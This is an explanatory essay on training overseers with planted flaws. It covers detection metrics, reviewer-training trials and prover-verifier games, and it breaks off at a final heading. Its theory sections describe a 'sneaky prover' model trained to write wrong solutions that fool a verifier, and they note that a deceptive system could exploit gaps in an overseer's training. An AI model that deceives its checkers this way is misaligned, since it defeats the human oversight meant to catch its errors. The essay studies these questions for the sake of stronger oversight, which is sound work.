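# Training human overseers on machine-generated subtly flawed work

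## What planted flaws are for, and how error detection is measured

Much skilled work is reviewed before anyone relies on it. Referees read manuscripts, programmers review each other's code, and radiologists read scans. An overseer is the person or AI model that decides whether a piece of work is acceptable. AI systems now produce a growing share of this work, often faster than experts can read it. One proposal for making overseers better is to train them on work containing planted flaws, which are errors inserted on purpose. Planted flaws are useful because there is a record of where each one is and what is wrong there. A natural flaw is an error that arose unintentionally in ordinary work. The source of the planted flaws, called the generator, can be a person or a simple program, but it is increasingly a language model instructed to make the errors hard to see.

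AI-made work tends to look right even when it is wrong. The clearest cases come from mathematics, because a proof either holds or doesn't. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that OpenAI released 722 machine-written manuscripts in October 2026, about half of them unverified. Within days, three had to be taken down over a sign error and fourteen needed revision. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, ran a checking system over 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in every one. OpenAI's internal models had missed all of these mistakes. A polished manuscript can also hide a bad method. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit of AI-written research in which checkers who saw only the finished manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, on a set where random guessing would score about 50%.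 With the records of how the work was done, accuracy rose to 81.5%.

Natural flaws are common, but trainers still plant others because nobody has a complete list of the natural ones. Trainees need to learn whether the flaws they flagged were real and whether they missed any. Natural work provides hardly any feedback on misses. Liu describes a number-theory manuscript that three leading AI systems checked over twelve rounds without finding an error, after which a different checker found one. A trainee who had passed the manuscript after round twelve would have been marked correct despite missing the error.

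Experts can build an answer key by hand, but the work is slow and the experts disagree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built its test set from AI-written proofs, each refereed by two or three mathematicians. The researchers discarded one AI system's proofs because they contained too many errors, and kept only proofs on which the referees agreed. That left 16 proofs with 24 known errors. Dropping the disputed cases probably also drops the hard ones. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues had two clinicians check AI-written arguments about surgery sentence by sentence. Nobody had planted any particular error in the arguments. The clinicians agreed that 598 sentences were flawed and disagreed about another 479.

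### One planted flaw in full

Take a function that works out a week's pay, where hours beyond 40 earn one and a half times the normal rate. Here is a sound version:

```python
def weekly_pay(hours, rate):
    # hours beyond 40 earn 1.5 times the normal rate
    overtime = max(hours - 40, 0)
    return (hours - overtime) * rate + overtime * rate * 1.5
```

A generator alters the last line:

```python
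    return hours * rate + overtime * rate * 1.5
```

The new line reads naturally: pay for the hours, plus overtime at time and a half. It even gives the right answer for anyone who works 40 hours or fewer, so a quick trial with a 38-hour week turns up nothing. For 45 hours at $20 an hour, though, it returns $1,050, and the right figure is $950. The note a reviewer should have written goes something like this:

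> The last line pays overtime hours at 2.5 times the rate instead of 1.5 because `hours` already includes them. At 45 hours and $20, the function overpays by $100. Using `hours - overtime` in the first term fixes this.

The note matters as much as the verdict, because an overseer can reject the function only because the comment seems too short, and an accept-or-reject score would count that as a success. Recchia and colleagues complain that oversight researchers have mostly relied on such scores and seldom checked whether the overseer found the real problem.

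Now suppose the sound version had stored the first 40 hours in a variable called `regular`, and the generator had changed only the last line. The flawed version would still compute `regular` but never use it. A trainee could do very well on a hundred such items by looking for unused variables, without learning anything about pay. Such a leftover is an artefact, a trace of how the flaw was made that lets a trainee spot it without understanding the error.

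Making good planted flaws takes more labour than the example suggests. For one of their sets, Recchia and colleagues started with 187 expert solutions to university-level problems, split them into numbered steps, and told a GPT-4 model to corrupt one step in each and report which one it was, the resulting wrong answer and an explanation. People then checked and repaired the output, which left 95 problems. For another set, on graduate-level science, the experts reworked 165 of the flawed solutions the machine had drafted, mostly to make them more deceptive, and accepted 33 unchanged.

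### Teaching, attention and measurement

People plant flaws for three different purposes, and a flaw that serves one may be useless for another.

The most obvious purpose of planted flaws is to teach overseers to find errors. The overseer judges an item, then compares that judgment with the recorded error. The overseer learns from this record, so the more precisely it explains the flaw, the better. AI models can learn this way too. OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into model-written code to train critics, which are AI models that describe in words what is wrong with a piece of work.

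Keeping attention up is a separate matter, and it depends on prevalence, the share of items that contain a flaw. People miss a larger fraction of targets when targets are rare, a pattern that psychologists call the low-prevalence effect and that is hard to eliminate. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in only 10% of displays. Scattering 50 extra displays with a known T, each followed by feedback, among 250 ordinary ones raised the hit rate on the ordinary ones, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%. A later experiment in the series suggests that the improvement came partly from the extra Ts making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone. Airport security software similarly projects images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, but Riz à Porta, Sterchi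 and Schwaninger (2022) point out in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that these images can contain artefacts.

The third purpose of planted flaws is measurement. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran them through eleven AI reviewing set-ups. The best caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Every set-up missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Litvak's first batch of errors had been far too easy, and only deleting text from the papers made the test hard enough. Unlike teaching, measurement also requires keeping the errors secret, and Litvak concedes that publishing the benchmark ends its usefulness.

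Teaching with planted flaws is meant to produce transfer, meaning improvement on flaws of a kind or origin that the overseer did not practise on, but transfer is not safe to assume. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two targets, a T and an O, and used only one of them in the extra displays, detection of that target rose and detection of the other did not. Finding letters on a screen is very different from finding a subtle error in a proof, but the experiment isolates the concern well that practice may improve detection only of what it contained.

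### Suspicion and discernment

Counting the flaws an overseer catches is nearly useless on its own, because an overseer who flags everything catches every flaw. Measuring error detection therefore requires two numbers. The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed items that the overseer flags (medicine calls it sensitivity). The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items that the overseer flags.

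Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks like hearing a faint tone in noise, turns this pair into two more informative numbers. It supposes that every item gives the overseer some inner sense of wrongness. Flawed items give more of it on average, but the amounts vary and the two groups overlap, so the overseer has to pick a level and flag whatever exceeds it. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two groups' averages. The criterion, c, is where the overseer has drawn the line, relative to the point midway between them:

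d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. It is the point with that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The z of 50% is 0, the z of 84% is about 1, and the z of 16% is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the overseer can't tell flawed work from sound work at all. A positive c means the overseer is reluctant to flag work, and a negative c means the overseer flags it readily.

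Suppose a training course raises an overseer's hit rate from 60% to 80%, while the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 25%. A report that gave only the hit rate would make the course look like a success.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% (z = 0.25) | 80% (z = 0.84) |
| False-alarm rate | 10% (z = −1.28) | 25% (z = −0.67) |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.52 |
| c | 0.51 | −0.08 |

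The trainee has become more suspicious, but their discrimination (their ability to tell flawed work from sound work) hasn't changed. Telling everyone to flag more might have had the same effect for less money.

Whether the extra suspicion is worthwhile depends on how common flaws are and how much harm a missed flaw does compared with a false alarm. Suppose this overseer reviews 2,000 items, 5% of which are flawed. Before training, the overseer flags 250 items, of which 60 are flawed. After training, the overseer flags 555, of which 80 are flawed, so there are 20 more catches and 285 more false alarms. This is an improvement only if a missed flaw does more harm than about fourteen false alarms. Accuracy is no help here, since an overseer who never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time. Nie and colleagues raise the same objection for cases where sound solutions are rare, since a checker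 can then score well by rejecting everything.

Such shifts occur in both AI models and people. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to judge restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and varied the thoroughness of the checking claimed in an accompanying note. When the evidence didn't identify which restaurant each review described, false alarms rose with the more elaborate notes from 39% to 60% and c fell from −0.94 to −1.59, while d′ went from 2.42 to 2.66. The models caught at least 99% of the errors throughout, and d′ is hard to estimate precisely when hit rates are that close to 100%, so the change in c is the firmer finding. In *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) cite factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as a work shift goes on. The usual cause is a drifting criterion, and a remedy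 that works on the criterion would fail if the inspectors were instead losing their ability to see the faults.

Stanislaw and Todorov also note that d′ is independent of the criterion only if the sense of wrongness follows a bell curve for both groups of items, with the same spread in each. Testing that assumption requires graded ratings rather than yes-or-no verdicts, which is one reason to ask overseers how sure they are.

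### Four questions for any study

Research on the Bad News Game shows why a test of error detection needs true items as well as false ones. The game teaches players the tricks behind false social-media posts by showing them weakened examples, much as training on planted flaws does. An early study found that players came to believe false posts less, but its test contained 18 false posts and only 3 true ones. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, repeated the study four times with more true posts and 353 students in all. Belief in the false posts fell again, but belief in the true posts fell by nearly as much, and players got no better at telling them apart. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed data from five earlier studies and also found no improvement.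 Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), whose team includes one of the game's developers, then pooled 33 experiments on games and videos, with 37,025 participants, in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They found that discrimination improved and that participants did not become more suspicious overall. The larger pool deserves more weight, but it doesn't cancel the earlier null results.

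The first thing to check in any such study is whether it had a control group, because people change between a first test and a second even when nobody has taught them anything. In Graham and colleagues' experiments, students who had only played Tetris also became slightly more distrustful on the second test.

Litvak did not count false alarms, and could not easily have done so, because the ten papers had flaws of their own that nobody had assessed. A complaint about an unplanted error might be a false alarm or might identify a real flaw. The system that caught 71 errors made 512 comments and the one that caught 30 made 125, so some of the gap may come from commenting more. That can't explain the whole gap, because another version of the leading model made more comments (704) but caught fewer errors (66).

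Interpreting a test score requires knowing whether the flaws were natural or planted. If trainees practise on one generator's errors and then sit a test made by the same generator, a high score could come from skill, from familiarity with that generator's typical errors, or from artefacts. Litvak says the benchmark's most important limitation is that it is unknown how closely planted errors resemble real ones. A test built from natural errors has no complete answer key, so it can score overseers only against errors that somebody has already found.

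It also matters whether there was a delayed test. An overseer who has just worked through fifty flawed items expects the next one to be flawed too, and the letter searches suggest that this expectation alone can raise the hit rate. A second test some weeks later, on work with flaws at their usual rate, gives the expectation time to fade.

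## Theory: why practice on deliberately flawed work might help

What an overseer can learn from planted flaws depends partly on what the flaws are like, and therefore on how someone made them. An ideal flaw would be hard to see, definitely wrong, easy to produce and similar to the errors in ordinary work. No existing method achieves all four.

### Five ways to make a flaw

The oldest method is hand editing, in which an expert introduces an error into sound work and records what it is. Experts know which mistakes their colleagues make, so the results can be realistic, but the process is slow and covers only errors the expert thinks of.

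Rule-based mutation takes far less work. A program applies changes from a fixed list, such as swapping a plus for a minus or "more than" for "at least", and can make thousands of them quickly. But some of the changes do no harm. If a payroll program checks whether someone worked more than 40 hours before adding overtime, changing the test to "at least 40" alters nobody's pay, because a person who works exactly 40 hours has no overtime. The program records where it made each change, but somebody still has to check whether the change broke anything. Also, few natural flaws consist of one swapped symbol.

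A prompted language model can make more varied changes. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, asked a small OpenAI model to insert subtle bugs into correct solutions to programming puzzles. They kept an altered program only if it was still valid code and failed at least one of the puzzle's tests. The median alteration was seven characters long. Tests make it easy to check whether a change introduced a bug, but most other subjects have no equivalent. When Recchia and colleagues had a model corrupt university-level solutions for the FindTheFlaws datasets, four of the 95 that passed human review still reached the right answer by coincidence, despite serious calculation errors.

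FindTheFlaws also shows what expert revision adds to a model's draft. For the graduate-level science questions, 17 of the 20 experts had relevant PhDs. Recchia and colleagues asked them for errors that would fool a non-expert with a calculator and time to search the internet, and for a first wrong step that other experts would agree on. In 19 cases the team changed the answer options, most often because the expert couldn't build a good deceptive argument for any of the original wrong answers.

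The experts also had to make every flawed solution end in a wrong answer, but natural flaws don't always lead to one. In the programming part of FindTheFlaws, some arguments reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons, and both AI models and human annotators often missed the errors in them. A trainee who practises only on flaws that make the final answer wrong gets no experience with these harder flaws, where the answer is right but the reasoning isn't.

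Another approach is to collect errors that have already fooled a checker. Recchia and colleagues gathered 319 medical exam questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly according to the answer key. These errors occurred naturally, although the selection favours one model's weaknesses. It is hard to know which answers are really wrong. On 97 of the questions, neither of two clinicians chose the answer in the key, and the clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. Selecting questions where a good model disagrees with the answer key will also pick up mistakes in the key.

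Finally, developers can train a model to deceive a checker. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and each $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The trained model set out every step neatly but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, rounded up to four gallons and calculated that each flatmate owes $100. The correct result is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each owes $75. An automatic comparison with the known answer shows that the solution is wrong, but nothing records where the mistake is.

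| Method | Subtlety | Certainty of the label | Cost | Likeness to natural flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand editing | High with a good expert | High | High | Good, within the expert's imagination |
| Rule-based mutation | Mostly low | Location certain, harm needs testing | Very low | Poor |
| Prompting a model | Varies | Needs tests or human review | Low before review | Uncertain |
| Selecting errors that fooled a checker | High for that checker | Often disputed | High, mostly for labelling | Best, but a skewed sample |
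| Training a model to deceive a checker | Grows with training | Wrong answer certain, location unknown | High at first, then low | Uncertain |

Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the errors in their study may differ from those of a model that is actually trying to deceive. They suggest adversarial training as a remedy, which has a mathematical theory behind it.

### The prover-verifier game

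The theory began with interactive proofs in computer science, in which a powerful but untrustworthy prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier relies only on what it can check. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a game between two neural networks that learn by playing against each other.

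In Kirchner and colleagues' version, the prover is a language model with two roles. The helpful prover, h, tries to write correct solutions that the verifier will accept. The sneaky prover, s, tries to write incorrect solutions that the verifier will accept. The verifier, v, sees a problem x and a solution z, and gives the solution a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct. Write C(x, z) = 1 if the solution's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The designers want two properties:

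- **Completeness:** for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier gives it a score of 1.
- **Soundness:** for every problem and every possible prover, the verifier gives any incorrect solution a score of 0.

Soundness amounts to a 100% hit rate on every flaw that anyone could write. Completeness rules out false alarms on the helpful prover's work, but also requires that prover never to make a mistake. Kim and Lee (2026) object in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that this mixes up solving problems with explaining solutions. They split the two jobs between a solver and a translator that rewrites the solver's work in checkable form, and prove a similar theorem for that arrangement.

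The verifier's reward depends on how well its scores match the truth:

R_V = −½ E[ℓ(v(x, h(x)), C(x, h(x)))] − ½ E[ℓ(v(x, s(x)), C(x, s(x)))]

E is an average over problems, and ℓ is a penalty that equals zero only when the score matches C. Half the weight goes to helpful solutions and half to sneaky ones. The prover's reward is:

R_P = ½ E[r(v(x, h(x)), C(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − C(x, s(x)))]

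The second input to r is 1 if the prover kept to its role and 0 if it didn't. r must always be higher when the prover keeps to its role than when it doesn't, and among solutions that keep to the role, r must increase with the verifier's score. One rule that works is to set r to the verifier's score if the prover keeps to its role and to −1 if it doesn't. A sneaky prover then gets a reward of 0.9 for a wrong solution that the verifier scores at 0.9, and −1 if it accidentally writes a correct one.

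Kirchner and colleagues prove that the prover and verifier are at a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium if and only if completeness and soundness both hold. In this equilibrium, the verifier first commits to a way of scoring, chosen to account for the prover's best response, and the prover then makes that response.

The proof of soundness is by contradiction. Suppose the players are at equilibrium, but the verifier would give some incorrect solution a score above 0. The verifier's penalty at equilibrium is zero, so the sneaky prover can't already be using that solution. Switching to it would earn the sneaky prover more, so its current strategy isn't a best response and the players aren't at equilibrium.

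Anil and colleagues compared eight orderings of the prover's choice, the verifier's choice and the arrival of the problem. Only the two in which the verifier commits before everything else guarantee both properties. If the prover commits first, the verifier can exploit any pattern in the prover's messages, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information.

A course built on a fixed set of planted flaws resembles the wrong order of play, because the generator has finished before the trainee starts adapting to it. Anil and colleagues warn that a verifier can reach high accuracy by detecting the prover's "tell", an artefact that happens to accompany wrong answers. To guard against this, they freeze the verifier and keep optimising the prover's messages against it. They tried this on a toy task where the verifier sees only part of an image and the prover sends it a location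 to look at. A verifier trained with a wholly cooperative prover accepted every false claim, while one trained against a prover with its own objective rejected nearly all of them. This is the basis for optimism about adversarial practice, since an opponent that keeps searching for weaknesses gives the verifier a chance to fix them.

### Why networks and people fall short of the theorem

The theorem requires a prover that can write any solution and always finds the one that best fools the verifier. A trained network finds only what its training happens to reach, so a verifier may look sound because the prover hasn't found its blind spot yet. Kirchner and colleagues say that their language models don't match the assumptions and that training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. In their experiments, the reward rule that followed the theory more closely worked less well in training than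 one that departed from it.

Another problem is that good average performance doesn't guarantee good worst-case performance. At the theorem's equilibrium, the verifier's average penalty is exactly zero, so it makes no mistakes on any problem. Real training stops somewhere above zero, and a 1% error rate could mean occasional mistakes on all types of problem or certain failure on one type, which an adversary would look for. Hammond and Adam-Day redesigned the game around the worst case for this reason, after proving that Anil and colleagues' result fails once some of its restrictions on the players are relaxed. Low average error limits worst-case error only if the problems are regular enough, and they aren't always.

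For human overseers, the most troublesome assumption in Anil and colleagues' setup is that the available verifiers include a perfect one. Applied to a person, this means that the trainee could judge every item correctly by adopting the right way of checking.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop the idea of a perfect checker and ask what can still be guaranteed. In their model, a person tests an AI system's claim through a series of small checks, rejects it at the first failure, and accepts it after enough passes. Suppose that a check done properly lets a false claim through with probability at most q, and that the person does it properly with probability at least c. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most:

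1 − c(1 − q)

Take a check that catches half of all false claims when done properly, and suppose that the person wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim. If the AI system answers every question adequately, the formulas give these results:

| Checks done properly | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 60% | 9 | 1% |

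The last column is a minimum, since a botched check may still give the right result, but even modest unreliability quickly eliminates the guarantee. Practice on planted flaws could help by raising c. However, c has to hold for any answer the AI system gives, including one chosen to confuse, whereas a training course score is an average over one generator's flaws. The value of q is often unknown too. If a conference schedule has 20 requirements, someone who checks one at random has at least a 1-in-20 chance of catching a faulty schedule, but nobody can calculate a similar minimum for reading an essay.

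### The psychological case

These theorems don't explain how a person gets better at checking. The best support on that point comes from research on how people learn from their own mistakes. Metcalfe and colleagues (2024) report that experiments have largely found that making an error usually helps people remember the right answer, as long as they get corrective feedback. Early theorists such as B. F. Skinner had assumed that making errors would entrench them. *Learning from Errors*, an earlier review by Metcalfe (2017), advises letting people make and correct mistakes while the stakes are low, so that they perform well when the stakes are high.

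*Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of testing and feedback, reports that people correct confident errors more readily than hesitant ones. It relates this to theories in which people learn in proportion to how wrong their expectations were. This gives trainers a reason besides realism to make planted flaws subtle. An overseer who confidently passes a flawed proof is surprised when they later see the flaw, whereas spotting an obvious flaw teaches them little.

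A planted flaw is somebody else's mistake, however, and people seem to learn more from their own. In the experiments of *Can we learn from errors?*, participants corrected false memories more easily after retrieving the wrong answer themselves than after seeing it. *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts* describes research in which students who first struggled with a problem themselves later outscored students who learned from classmates' failed attempts. Trainers can address this by having trainees commit to a verdict before seeing the answer, so that missing a flaw is the trainee's own error. This should teach more than reading through a collection of annotated flaws.

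Trainees can also compare a planted flaw with the sound original. *Learning to Solve Trigonometry Problems That Involve Algebraic Transformation Skills* describes studies in which students benefited from comparing correct and incorrect examples, or expressions that look alike but work differently, such as y³ + y³ = 2y³ and y³ × y³ = y⁶. Comparing the two versions of the payroll function similarly directs attention to whether `hours` already includes the overtime. But if the flawed version also leaves a variable unused, the comparison teaches trainees to look for that artefact just as efficiently.

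A trainer who holds the answer key can give feedback within seconds, which is rarely possible with natural work. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* concludes that feedback helps little if it only tells people whether they were right or wrong, and that they need the correct answer. Metcalfe also considers it crucial to analyse the reasoning behind the mistake.

The same mechanism makes mislabelled flaws dangerous. In one experiment in *Memory and truth*, people sometimes received a false answer as feedback after they had answered correctly. They later recalled 68% of these false answers, but only 58% of the true answers they had received after an error. People can remember a false answer without believing it, but a trainee has little reason to doubt the official answer key.

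How hard the flaws should be depends on the learner. One explanation for why erroneous examples help, given in *The influence of the order and congruency of correct and erroneous worked examples*, is that they bring the learner to an impasse, which prompts reflection and then repair. *Learning from errors?*, a study of medical students learning statistics, similarly says that confusion can force deeper thought. But cognitive load theory suggests that this is less likely to help beginners, because someone struggling to follow the material has no attention to spare for puzzles. *The Role of Worked Examples in Supporting Early Math Learning* reports that fully worked solutions suit novices for this reason. According to *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts* (2026), erroneous examples help people learn rules in well-structured subjects like mathematics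 when they already have suitable knowledge. It therefore seems sensible to start with correct examples, then introduce flaws and make them subtler as the trainee improves.

Kirchner and colleagues found a loose parallel in machines. Training became unstable when the verifier was much smaller than the prover, and the verifier stopped getting more robust when the two were the same size. Poorly tuned settings may explain some of this.

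Much of the research on confident errors and feedback tests whether people remember a corrected answer. An overseer has to recognise a similar mistake in a new proof. The psychology research makes it plausible that practice helps, but it doesn't establish how much the benefit carries over to new work.

### Reasons for doubt

An adversary can avoid the kinds of error that the training covered. Ordinary mathematical work contains many slips in algebra and very few invented theorems, so an overseer trained on ordinary-looking errors may never get into the habit of looking up citations, and a deceptive system needs only one such gap. Procedure may protect better than skill. Zhang and colleagues show that if an overseer keeps making some checks at random, a guarantee holds even when the AI system's answers steer all the other checks towards harmless places. The guarantee still requires the overseer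 to carry out the random checks reliably.

The apparent benefit of practice may also come only from increased suspicion. Partway through the medical work for FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues told their clinicians that the model got only 20% of these questions right. The main clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, and agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians barely changed. This is a rough comparison, because the questions before and after the warning were different. Still, the warning may have improved one clinician's score by twelve points without teaching any medicine, since distrust alone will raise accuracy when four in five answers are wrong.

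Finally, practice in checking can't replace knowledge of the subject. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one AI model question another about its answers before accepting or rejecting them. On graduate-level science questions, answers accepted without revision were right 84% of the time, about 30 percentage points more often than the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, the answers accepted by some weaker pairs of models were no more likely to be right than the rest, or were even less likely. The questioners followed the same procedure but lacked the subject knowledge to use it. Neither model had practised on planted flaws, so the study doesn't test training, but it does show the limits of a good checking routine.

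A well-explained flaw probably teaches the subject too, but a textbook might teach it just as well.

### Predictions that separate the two accounts

The optimistic account is that practice teaches people to recognise errors, while the sceptical account is that it teaches them to distrust everything and to recognise one generator's habits. Both predict the same hit rate on a test made by that generator, so distinguishing them requires other tests.

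The false-alarm rate is the easiest way to tell whether practice has improved an overseer's discrimination or only made them more suspicious. The overseer in the earlier example began with a hit rate of 60%, a false-alarm rate of 10% and a d′ of 1.53. If practice improves discrimination, the hit rate could reach 80% while false alarms stay at 10%, which would raise d′ to 2.12. If practice only makes the overseer more suspicious, hits and false alarms will both rise and d′ will stay near 1.5.

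The accounts also differ on unfamiliar flaws, such as natural ones or those from a different generator. An optimist expects some of the improvement to carry over to these flaws, and expects trainees to be able to explain what is wrong with the items they reject. A sceptic expects most of the improvement to vanish and the explanations to be vague or mistaken, even when the verdicts are right.

The choice of comparison group also matters because it determines which explanations a study can test. If a group that is only warned about flaws does as well as the trained group, the training helped by making people more suspicious. If a group that spends the same hours studying the subject does as well, the training helped by teaching the subject, and planting the flaws added nothing.

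The hardest test would borrow Anil and colleagues' safeguard. After the overseers' training stops, the generator would keep searching for errors that they miss. If practice has removed real weaknesses, the search should take longer against trained overseers than against untrained ones. A sceptic would expect it to take about as long for both.

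## Controlled experiments with seeded errors in manuscripts and worked solutions

Medical journals were planting errors in manuscripts long before language models could, mostly to test how well their reviewers read. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports a randomised trial of reviewer training at the *BMJ*, which recruited 609 of the journal's reviewers and included an untrained control group and a delayed test. The training covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a clinical trial critically. It included exercises, but the planted errors were in the test papers and served only to measure the result. The trial is therefore good evidence on whether a short course helps experts find planted flaws, but only indirect evidence on whether planted flaws make good teaching material.

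### The *BMJ* trial

The researchers took three published papers, each reporting a randomised trial of a way of organising clinical work, such as keeping medical records. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and added nine major and five minor methodological errors to each paper. The errors were serious enough that rejection was the right recommendation for all three.

Everyone reviewed the first paper before any training. One group then attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-taught package by post, and the control group got nothing. The second paper arrived two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later. Two researchers who didn't know which group a reviewer belonged to counted the major errors each review identified.

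In the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%, according to a later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008). They did worse on the five minor errors, for which *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022) gives averages of 0.85 to 1.09 across the three papers.

An earlier trial had produced an equally low baseline. In 1998, Godlee and two colleagues put eight weaknesses into a paper that a medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither concealing the authors' identities nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference. One of the five groups didn't know it was in a study, and the groups' scores did not differ significantly. This makes it less likely that reviewers do badly in these trials only because they put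 less effort into a test paper.

The table gives the average number of major errors, out of nine, that each group in the *BMJ* trial found after the training.

| Group | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 |

On the second paper, reviewers who had the package found an average of one more major error than the controls, and those assigned to the workshop found 0.83 more. Both differences remained after adjusting for each reviewer's performance on the first paper, where all three groups had found about 2.6 major errors. But about half of the gap came from the controls getting worse. Perhaps the second paper was harder and training more than made up for it, or perhaps reviewers who had received nothing for taking part were losing interest.

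By the third paper the advantage had shrunk to 0.66 errors for the package and 0.47 for the workshop, and neither was statistically significant after adjustment. The trainees found more errors in the third paper than in the second, which suggests they had not forgotten their training, but the controls improved faster. The controls may have learned from reviewing two papers with seeded errors. Dropout may also have contributed. Reviewers who quit after the first paper had found 2.11 major errors in it, against 2.67 for those who continued, so the control average would have risen if the group's weaker reviewers kept leaving.

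How much benefit remained depends on the analysis. *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a Cochrane systematic review of evidence up to April 2022, found ten randomised trials of reviewer training but had figures on error detection from only one. In that trial, 418 reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine major errors with training and 2.7 without, a difference of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90). These appear to be the results for the *BMJ* trial's third paper with the two trained groups combined. Combining the groups without adjusting for the first paper gives a clearer difference than Schroter and colleagues' own comparison. Cochrane still rates the certainty as low. A lasting gain of half an error per paper is plausible, but trained reviewers would still miss nearly two-thirds of the major errors.

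A bigger limitation, for anyone worried that training makes reviewers too suspicious, is that the trial included no sound papers. On the second paper, 76% of the controls recommended rejection, compared with 84% of the workshop group and 92% of the package group. On the third, 91% of the package group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the controls, even though the package group's advantage in finding errors was no longer statistically significant. All these extra rejections were correct, but with ordinary submissions some would have fallen on good papers, and the trial can't show how many.

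The error counts suggest some real learning, because reviewers had to name a problem to get credit for it. Trained reviewers also spent no longer on their reviews than controls did. But reviewers who have become more suspicious may catch more real errors simply by complaining about more things, and the trial did not count mistaken complaints as an outcome.

Verdicts alone would have been even harder to interpret. Callaham's study of editors' ratings of reviewers used a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many of these flaws as poorly rated ones, but how often a reviewer recommended acceptance was a poor guide to how many flaws that reviewer could find.

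In the 2008 analysis, the error reviewers spotted most often in all three papers was biased randomisation, a faulty way of deciding which participants get which treatment. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it. The errors reviewers tended to miss included ones about the study's context. Anyone trained to appraise clinical trials will check randomisation, but a problem with context has no obvious place on a checklist.

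Reviewers may have been able to spot more errors than these counts show. Schroter and colleagues point out that a reviewer who has found enough errors to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. Some reviewers also found the original articles in a literature search and realised that someone had deliberately added errors, which made them look harder. How an overseer handles an item they know is a test doesn't show how they would handle ordinary work.

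Of the workshop attenders who answered the question, 81% expected their reviews to improve, as did 82% of the package users who reviewed the second paper. But when editors scored the reviews without counting errors, the package group and the controls differed by only 0.29 points on a five-point scale, less than the 0.4 that the researchers had decided beforehand would matter to a journal. By the third paper there was no significant difference.

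Schroter and colleagues suggested that something between a one-day workshop and a year's postgraduate course might work better. One such course now exists in Berlin, where doctoral students spend about 18 weeks on lectures, homework and workshops, and review manuscripts that the *BMJ* is currently considering. *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course* follows 80 of these students and mainly compares how editors rate their reviews before and after the course. The study had no planted errors or randomised control group, so it can't establish whether the course makes anyone better at finding flaws.

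### Surface errors and errors of meaning

Proofreading for spelling is a different job from judging a study's methods. A misspelled word is wrong whatever the rest of the sentence says, but a reader can see what is wrong with the faulty line in the payroll function only by working out what it does.

*Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples* (Beege, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 128 students. The programming examples contained syntactic errors (in the structure of the code), semantic errors (in its logic), both or neither. The researchers expected the type of error to affect how much students learned, and this effect to depend on how accurately students found and corrected the errors.

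Anyone designing a course for overseers also needs to separate typing slips from faulty reasoning. If a test mixes the two, a trainee can raise their hit rate by reading more carefully for slips, which is little preparation for checking polished AI-made work. The *BMJ* papers avoided this problem because their errors concerned research methods. The mathematics lessons described next also avoid it, because their mistakes come from misunderstanding how numbers work.

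### Wrong solutions as teaching material

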